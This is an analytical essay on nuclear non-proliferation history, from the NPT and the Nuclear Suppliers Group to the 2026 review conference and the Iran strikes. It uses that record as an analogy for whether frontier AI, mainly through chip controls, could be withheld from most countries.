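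These promises are not equally easy to enforce. A non-nuclear-weapon state must give up weapons as soon as it joins, and inspectors then look for violations. Article VI has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but its advisory opinions are not binding. The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts, often under agreements with each other, and the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

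Iran has long claimed a right to enrich uranium under Article IV, but the United States denies that the article covers enrichment. The treaty does not explicitly ban owning centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs as well as reactors. If Iran's reading is correct, a country can follow the rules until it is close to a bomb and then leave. Article X lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

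### India and the suppliers' club

India stayed out of the NPT and on 18 May 1974 exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had provided, and the United States had supplied the heavy water that slowed the reactor's neutrons. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes.

The next year, seven exporters met in London to agree on stricter rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which cooperated on this despite the Cold War. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require safeguards on the exports they listed and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.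 This largely shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of the civil market, since none of them would put its weapons material under inspection.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopt guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws rather than a treaty. Countries that want to buy have no vote, so the group added a division between suppliers and customers to the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The group is also the closest nuclear precedent for the condition that all holders of a technology must refuse to supply it, though its members did not always act together. China joined in 2004 and then sold more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered them.

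The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. With fixed periods, the states without the bomb could have made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. In May 1995 they gave up that leverage and accepted an indefinite extension without a vote. In return they got a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect because some of the required countries have not ratified it. They have not established a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

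### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested nuclear weapons openly in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister and soon afterwards foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer. He argued that the indefinite extension of the NPT had permanently legitimized those five countries' arsenals, and that India had gained nothing from its years of restraint after 1974. He added that many of the countries urging India to renounce the bomb were themselves protected by another country's nuclear weapons, in an area that ran from Vancouver to Vladivostok and left out Africa and southern Asia. Singh wrote that India would accept universal disarmament or equal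 security for all countries, but not permanent inequality.

The usual reply is that a state without the bomb gains a lot if its neighbours renounce it too. Two neighbours that distrust each other might each like to be the only one with the bomb, but both would be safer if neither had it than if both did. Each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and inspections give it some reason to. Brazil is therefore safer if Argentina has no bomb, even if France keeps all its warheads. Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, made the related argument in 1985 that many states accept an unequal system because equality without restraint could be more dangerous for them. The near-universal membership of the NPT suggests that most governments agree, although some joined partly under pressure from allies or suppliers.

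This reply is strong for Brazil but much weaker for India. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan said for years that it would sign the NPT if India did, so joining might have removed one threat on India's borders, but China would have kept its weapons. The reply also explains only why a country without the bomb might want the treaty, not why five countries should keep their arsenals. Singh's word "apartheid" is unfair in one way, since states chose to join the NPT and can leave it, while black South Africans had no such choice. But it fits the 1967 cut-off, which gives countries a permanent status based on something they can no longer change.

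Ten years after Singh's essay, India got much of what it wanted without disarming. In September 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries, to exempt India from its rule requiring full safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree, after India repeated its pledge not to test again. India also agreed to separate its civil and military plants and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. But India could now buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, whereas countries such as Brazil had to renounce weapons to get the same access.

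Like Britain in 1958, India gained access after showing that it could build the bomb alone. Iran and North Korea were not given such access, so capability is clearly not enough. The United States wanted both Britain and India on its side. A state's legal class depends on whether it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, but its actual access to nuclear technology has also depended on its relations with the United States.

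### The order under strain

Many states without nuclear weapons eventually lost patience with Article VI. In July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member and so has no privileged class. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty does not bind them. Its first review conference ended in early December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to Nippon.com's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The NPT's members had failed to agree on one in May.

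Two wars have been fought over Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, having left questions unanswered for more than six years, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, Israel has never joined the treaty, and Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state whose enrichment sites were under inspection. A day after the American strikes, Rafael Grossi warned in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the whole non-proliferation regime "could crumble and fall".

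The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the material. The IAEA had last verified Iran's stock a few days before the bombing, when it included more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium contained over nine significant quantities of uranium-235, and about 97% of the work of enriching it to bomb grade was already done. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in June, after three months of war, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the enriched uranium was still unaccounted for on 19 November. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr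 power station.

Iran says it is keeping inspectors away because discussions on monitoring cannot go ahead under the threat of attack, but that it will resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the move, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after a similar report in 2006, so the procedure can work when the great powers agree.

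That month Iranian lawmakers also submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate on the question in November. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in 2003.

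The dispute also caused the NPT's review conference to end in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the document forward.

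Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the three failures on a single regional issue: plans for a Middle East zone in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. He describes the final obstacles well, but they were not the only disagreements. The Middle East zone was also part of the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so states that had accepted that deal had good reason to keep raising it.

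The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed in New York, mainly over arms control and testing, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the final version dropped or weakened, including criticism of expanding arsenals, a pledge against using nuclear weapons first, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. That last principle was the answer to Singh's charge that the 1995 decision had made the five arsenals permanent. The document would have omitted it even if Iran and the United States had compromised.

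Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks members still voice strong support for the treaty but have done too little to keep their promises. The failure to agree on a closing text did not change any state's legal obligations. The treaty still has 191 parties by the UN's count, and its ban on new nuclear-weapon states still applies. But in 1995 the states without the bomb gave up the power to let the treaty lapse. These conferences are now their main chance to press the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty on disarmament, and the next one is in 2031.

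## Why did so few states get the bomb, and what did the others lose?

Five years before the NPT opened for signature, President Kennedy feared a world with far more nuclear powers than exist today. Asked at a press conference on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said a future president might face as many as 25 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963).

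Nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. If the number is low because these states kept the bomb from everyone else, the nuclear record supports the prediction that AI will divide the world. It supports that prediction much less if most countries chose not to build one.

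### The forecasts of 1963

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

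Only two of the eight countries, China and Israel, had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, also built nuclear weapons.

McNamara also estimated how soon various countries could carry out a first test and how much they wanted to. These are some of his entries:

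| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built a bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built one in secret by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its weapons research |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built a bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
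| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built a bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built a bomb |

Technical ability alone was a poor predictor of which states got the bomb. Canada could have tested before Israel, but had almost no desire to. McNamara expected both India and Japan to decide according to what China did. China tested in October 1964. India eventually built a bomb, while Japan, which had an American promise of protection, did not. Japan was also the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, so the promise may not be the whole reason.

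American intelligence agencies were less worried than the president. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) put the cost of a minimal programme at $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and $20 million to $30 million a year after that. The agency listed eight countries with the means to build a nuclear force within ten years, but judged that only China had begun. It expected political and military considerations to matter more than differences in wealth and skill. According to an archive summary of the estimate, the CIA did not expect widespread proliferation in the next decade, and none occurred.

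After the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson asked a panel of outside advisers, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, what to do. The committee feared that an Indian or Japanese bomb would lead one country after another to build its own, including Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and Germany. It also thought other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The arms race lasted another two decades, but most other countries still did not build nuclear weapons.

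But the panel also said that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, and Kennedy had qualified his own warning with "unless we are successful." The United States then made such an effort. The small number of nuclear powers therefore doesn't show by itself whether the forecasters had overestimated how much other countries wanted the bomb or had alarmed their own government into restraining them.

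### Protection, politics and supply

Many countries that could have built a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that countries had to give up their nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection from NATO or the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union left its allies little choice. McNamara's table gives no estimates for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, only the words "USSR prohibits". American allies had more freedom, and the CIA warned in 1963 that West Germans would become more interested in a bomb if they doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

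Protection doesn't explain why neutral Sweden and Switzerland went without the bomb. Other explanations involve domestic politics and shared international norms. Scientists and military officers may want a bomb for the money and prestige it brings them, while a finance ministry or an export industry may fear the cost. Way and Weeks (2012) note that earlier statistical studies had reached a "surprising consensus" that domestic institutions explain little. They argue that institutions do matter in dictatorships where few people can stop the leader, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

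Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons matters more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. He points to regions that have declared themselves free of nuclear weapons, beginning with Latin America in 1967. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed that treaty, which let each show its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb. But it is hard to tell how much the norm influences governments, because one with no use for a bomb would forgo it even if there were no norm.

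Control of supply could explain why so few states got the bomb, regardless of how many wanted it. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology were an important cause of proliferation. Such transfers include bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. France, for instance, secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s. If such help spreads the bomb, refusing it should slow the spread.

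In the 1970s the United States stopped or limited other suppliers' exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got the suppliers to add safeguards. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts these as successes. But he also cites research by Scott Kemp concluding that a country with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. By Robichaud's count, some two dozen countries keep the ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Refusal to sell centrifuges does not explain why Japan and Germany don't have the bomb.

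### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists compare these explanations by listing every country in every year and looking for what distinguishes the years in which a country moved towards a bomb. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. It uses hazard models to estimate the chance that a country reaches a stage in a given year if it has not already done so. Movement towards the bomb was strongly associated with a country's level of economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's guarantee, and weak links to the world economy. Economic development mainly affects whether a country can build a bomb, while the other three factors affect whether its government wants one and what it would lose by trying.

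Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied separately why countries start a weapons programme and why they come to possess a weapon. They gave each country points for resources such as uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers and electricity. Countries with more of these resources were more likely to proliferate, as were countries with security problems. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but this is weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone, because a government that doesn't want the bomb has little reason not to join.

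In a later introduction to a collection of studies, Gartzke and Kroenig also report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. More surprisingly, they report that the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants for signs of weapons work, increases the probability of proliferation when it gives technical help to civil nuclear programmes.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes a broader case against civil nuclear aid, using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced threats. Aid lowers the cost of building a bomb, so a government that would not have started from nothing may be tempted to try in a crisis. Fuhrmann found the same link even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists, and concludes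 that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

Miller disagrees about power stations. He counts 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some time up to 2009 and never pursued a weapon. His count is slightly too high because it includes both Germanies and several countries that inherited their reactors when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia broke up. Of the 17 countries that sought the bomb from 1954 onwards, only five had already begun building a power reactor, and only Argentina had one running by then.

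Miller's comparison of annual rates depends on what counts as an energy programme. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction also count, the order reverses, with a 0.51% chance for countries with an energy programme and 0.20% for those without. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which may make a bomb easier to attempt. When he allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were still 40% higher with an energy programme, but the difference could have been due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, energy programmes were associated with slightly less pursuit of weapons.

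Of the countries that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. Miller thinks power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They bring inspectors and foreign contractors into the country, so a secret programme is easier to find. They also depend on imports. In 2017, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type, so most had much to lose from sanctions.

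Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. His agreements also cover research reactors, such as the Canadian one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. A country can learn a lot from a research reactor and trained physicists without depending on anyone else for its electricity, whereas a power station running on imported fuel creates that dependence. The agreements are also hard to interpret because a government already thinking about a bomb may sign them for that reason.

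All of these results rest on very few events. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 starts of weapons programmes in more than 6,000 country-years. In one of his models, the apparent effect of energy programmes falls by a quarter and loses statistical significance when he leaves out Iran. Scholars have proposed more than 30 supposedly significant causes of proliferation, but few explain the pattern well, and even fewer help predict which state will proliferate next.

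### Sweden, South Korea, South Africa and Pakistan

Sweden began secret work on nuclear weapons soon after 1945 and planned to make plutonium from its own uranium. According to the Wilson Center, American forecasters in 1957 expected it to build a bomb. Swedish officers wanted one, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, and a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Although Sweden was officially neutral, its planners also had some reason to hope for American help against a Soviet attack. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. It had settled the question mostly through domestic debate, and no supplier had stopped the program.

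South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme mainly because of American pressure. The United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay, so he began the programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the alliance and finance for South Korea's power reactors were at risk unless he cancelled the purchase, and he did so in 1976. Surveys now regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, so a norm against nuclear weapons is probably not what restrains their government.

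South Africa had much less to lose, because apartheid had already isolated it. Lavoy notes that American intelligence judged in 1966 that the country would need "substantial outside help" to get a bomb. But despite export controls, it developed its own method of enriching uranium and made six weapons that aircraft could carry. In 1989 the government chose to end the programme and get rid of the weapons, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. It also wanted to escape its isolation, though critics suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government.

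Pakistan started its programme in January 1972, weeks after it lost a war with India and lost the territory that became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's leader, had said years earlier that Pakistanis would get a bomb even if they had to eat grass or leaves. American pressure led France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan too. But Pakistan had a second route, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had come home in the mid-1970s with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistani agents bought the parts from Western firms, often one component at a time. The Wilson Center reports that China provided information on weapon design.

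The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. The 1966 intelligence estimate had warned that the superpowers might put other aims ahead of nonproliferation, and the United States did so with Pakistan. By the time it cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb.

Khan then became a supplier. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and trading companies in Malaysia, Dubai and elsewhere. Libya also received a bomb design. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no way to refuse these sales, because its members were governments and the sellers were private dealers, often in countries outside the group. In October 2003, American and allied authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya,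 and the network collapsed soon afterwards.

Robichaud thinks the controls held up "surprisingly well" even against Khan. That is fair if we count how many of his customers got a bomb. Libya made little use of what it bought, and North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test, in 2006. But Iran's first working centrifuges were based on the design that Khan took from the Netherlands, so one leak from one company contributed to two of the worst proliferation problems of the next half-century.

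Miller counts 17 countries that sought the bomb from 1954 onwards, seven of which got it. Pressure, sabotage, war or technical failure stopped some of the others, and denial of technology certainly delayed many. But far more countries with advanced industries never tried. Lack of interest, often encouraged by an ally's protection, explains this more than suppliers' refusal to sell them the technology.

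### Security without the bomb

Germany and Japan have gone without nuclear weapons since 1945, and no country has invaded either of them. Japan is close to being able to build a bomb. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per weapon, that would be enough for more than 5,000 weapons. An American security guarantee is cheaper than an arsenal and provokes the neighbours less, but the United States can withdraw it, just as the owner of an AI model can withdraw hosted access.

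Several governments are now worried about this. SIPRI reports that in 2025 Germany and other European states showed interest in adding French and British nuclear arrangements to the American ones, and that by March 2026 France was in talks with Germany and Britain. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes the SIPRI researcher Tytti Erasto as saying that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and their entry into NATO. Germany and Sweden have looked for more, or more reliable, protection from countries that already have the bomb, and neither has responded by starting a programme to build its own.

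Ukraine had no such protection. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, which agreed to send them to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not commit to fighting for them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force, because it could not hold off Russia with conventional weapons and nobody else would defend it. Russia's invasion has made this view much more popular. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had pressed Ukraine to disarm when he was president.

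Ukraine had the warheads but could not use them, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and could perhaps have taken control of the weapons within a year or two. Ukraine, which was nearly bankrupt and needed Western aid, would then have had to maintain ageing warheads without the Russian plants that made them. Russia might also have attacked before the engineers gained control.

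Cross-national research summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a programme at George Washington University, finds that a country's risk of attack rises as it approaches a bomb, particularly in disputes over territory. Rivals have a reason to strike before it has the weapon. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 fit this pattern. The risk drops sharply once the country has the bomb, but not below the risk for countries that never sought one. The comparison probably understates how much a bomb protects its owner, since countries that seek one tend to have dangerous neighbours to begin with.

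So Ukraine gave up something of value, though less than 1,900 usable weapons would have been worth. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also border Russia, were once part of the Soviet Union and have no nuclear weapons, but they joined NATO in 2004 and Russia has not invaded them. Ukraine had only a promise that its borders would be respected. Russia may simply want Ukraine more, but the most likely lesson is that a country without nuclear weapons needs a defender that is obliged to act.

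The case that Libya should regret disarming is weaker. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003 in return for an end to sanctions and isolation. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the West had used the disarmament deal to make Libya easier to attack, and North Korean officials have cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

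But Gaddafi had no bomb to give up. His engineers had assembled only small test groups of centrifuges, and the diversion of the ship in 2003 had exposed his supplier. He might not have built a bomb even with another eight years. NATO governments might have hesitated to bomb a country that was close to a weapon, or they might have bombed it sooner. Whether or not the deal left Gaddafi worse off, other leaders now have a reason to distrust similar offers, which may make future disarmament harder.

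### Prosperity without reactors

Countries have lost much less by going without nuclear power. Miller counted 31 countries with power reactors in 2017. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus have since started reactors and Germany and Taiwan have closed theirs, so the total is still only a little over 30. Well over 100 countries have no power reactors. Reactors make about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly half their share in the mid-1990s.

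Many of those countries are poor, but their lack of reactors has little to do with it. Australia, Denmark, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway are rich and have never had a nuclear power station. Austria, also rich, finished one in 1978 and then voted in a referendum not to switch it on. Pakistan is much poorer and has several reactors. Electricity from coal, gas, wind or a dam runs a factory as well as electricity from uranium, and a country can buy nuclear electricity without having a reactor, as Italy does from France. For a small, poor country, a reactor may even be a bad purchase, because a large one can supply so much of the country's electricity that its sudden shutdown would bring down the grid.

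India is the best test of what a country loses when it is shut out of the civil nuclear market, because suppliers largely excluded it until 2008. In the years before, its reactors ran short of uranium, and some operated at about half their capacity. The economy still grew quickly, powered mainly by coal. Since 2008, nuclear power's share of India's electricity has remained about 3%, so the lack of imported reactors and fuel evidently wasn't the reason it was small.

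Japan went through something harsher, the sudden loss of reactors it already relied on. It got more than a quarter of its electricity from them in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in 2011 it gradually shut them all down, and for almost two years from September 2013 it ran none. Power companies burned more imported gas, coal and oil instead. The government put the extra fuel bill for 2013 at about 3.6 trillion yen, or some 0.7% of national income. The extra fuel was expensive, but it kept the country supplied with electricity.

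These figures leave out some of the harm. Burning coal instead of uranium kills people through air pollution and warms the climate, and a country that imports gas depends on whoever sells it. Nuclear technology also has uses besides electricity, notably making the radioactive isotopes that hospitals use for scans, but not having the bomb hardly matters in medicine. The Netherlands, Belgium, South Africa and Australia, all without the bomb, are among the largest producers of the most important medical isotope.

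### When going without would cost more

A country without frontier AI could fare worse than a country without reactors if the substitutes for frontier AI were much poorer than those for nuclear power. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and open-weight or cheap ones. Electricity from other sources is about as good as nuclear electricity, and Japan's extra fuel bill gives an idea of how much more it can cost. If, for illustration, frontier models made workers in half of an economy 10% more productive than the next best models did, a country without them would lose about 5% of national income, seven times Japan's extra fuel bill as a share of income. If the premium were 1%, or lasted only the few months by which open-weight models trail, the loss would be smaller than Japan's.

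Countries without frontier AI might also fall further behind each year, if Amodei is right that the technology speeds up its own development. This did not happen to countries without nuclear reactors, because having a nuclear power station does not help a country much in inventing a better one.

AI have-nots would be less secure than Germany or Japan if their allies could not protect them equally well. A nuclear guarantee protects a whole country through the threat of retaliation, so the United States has been able to protect Japan for decades without giving it a bomb. Retaliation works poorly against a stream of AI-assisted break-ins and thefts, each too small to justify a war. Defending against those means finding and repairing flaws in the ally's own hospitals, banks and power grid, which requires using good AI there. A guarantor might provide that defense, but it would have to share access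 to its models.

AI have-nots might be more numerous than nuclear ones and less willing to go without. Most countries without nuclear weapons have no use for them, and many are safer under a treaty that also bans their neighbours from having them. But a government is unlikely to feel safer or richer because its neighbour also has to do without a good AI model. If holders withheld frontier AI, they would be denying almost every country something it wants to use, and they could not count on the voluntary restraint that did much to keep the number of nuclear powers at nine.

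## Can AI be withheld as fissile material can?

To keep frontier AI from nearly every country, its holders would need to control an input that others cannot get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that input is fissile material. People who want to restrict AI have mostly chosen chips as the equivalent, and four years of American chip controls provide some evidence of how well restricting chips works.

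### How inspectors keep track of bomb material

Highly enriched uranium cannot be copied. A state that wants more has to make it in an enrichment plant, which few states have. The material is also easy to recognise. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so an inspector with a detector can estimate how enriched the uranium in a sealed container is.

These properties make bookkeeping possible. For each part of a plant, inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

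missing = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 20, ships 15, and has 102 when inspectors measure it. The 3 kilograms unaccounted for are about an eighth of a "significant quantity", the amount the IAEA thinks a state would need for a first bomb. Part of any gap is measurement error or residue in the pipes. In a large plant, the error alone can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. At a reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

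Fissile material is also easier to control because the amount a bomb needs changes little. A better design needs less uranium, but physics limits how much less. Governments that know a country's uranium stock and its centrifuges can therefore estimate its breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough material for one weapon.

### AI's inputs, one by one

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms (the methods for training it), skilled staff and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues) rates each of these, and the finished model, on four properties that would help a government control it.

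| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements from early 2024, but most are easy to defend. Much of the data comes from the public internet, where anyone can copy it. A company can keep records such as its customers' chatbot conversations private, but it can't stop a rival from collecting similar ones.

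Methods are even harder to contain, because employees take them along when they change jobs. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Leading developers have since become more secretive, which probably slows the spread of new methods by some months. Secrecy is unlikely to stop their spread if Ord is right that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as wartime Los Alamos.

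Governments can influence where skilled people work, mainly through visas and research funding. But they can't count talent the way they count uranium, and a free country can't forbid its researchers to leave. China also trains plenty of its own researchers.

Chips are different because they are physical objects. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and two developers can't use the same capacity at once. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Chips are also difficult to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

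The chip trade is easier to control than the nuclear trade in that it depends on fewer suppliers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments can therefore block a sale without persuading dozens of others. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines resembles refusing to sell an enrichment plant, because a country without the machines has trouble making substitutes for the chips it can't buy.

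*Superintelligence Strategy* adds that chips matter more than the other inputs, citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and its benchmark scores. That is good evidence that more compute makes a model better. But the correlation covers models of very different sizes, so it does not show that a country with a tenth of the chips must have much worse models. A developer needs enough chips for one good training run, and its country's total may matter less.

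### What the chip comparison leaves out

Sastry and colleagues concede that customs officers find chips harder to detect than nuclear material because chips are not radioactive. They also concede that a satellite may reveal a data centre but not which model is running inside it, and that a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

The amount of compute that matters also changes, because better methods and hardware lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability. A limit on chips that is strict one year may therefore be loose a few years later. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls may delay others' access to a capability rather than prevent it. The holders are partly compensated because chips, unlike enriched uranium, go out of date within a few years, so a country that relies on smuggling has to keep smuggling.

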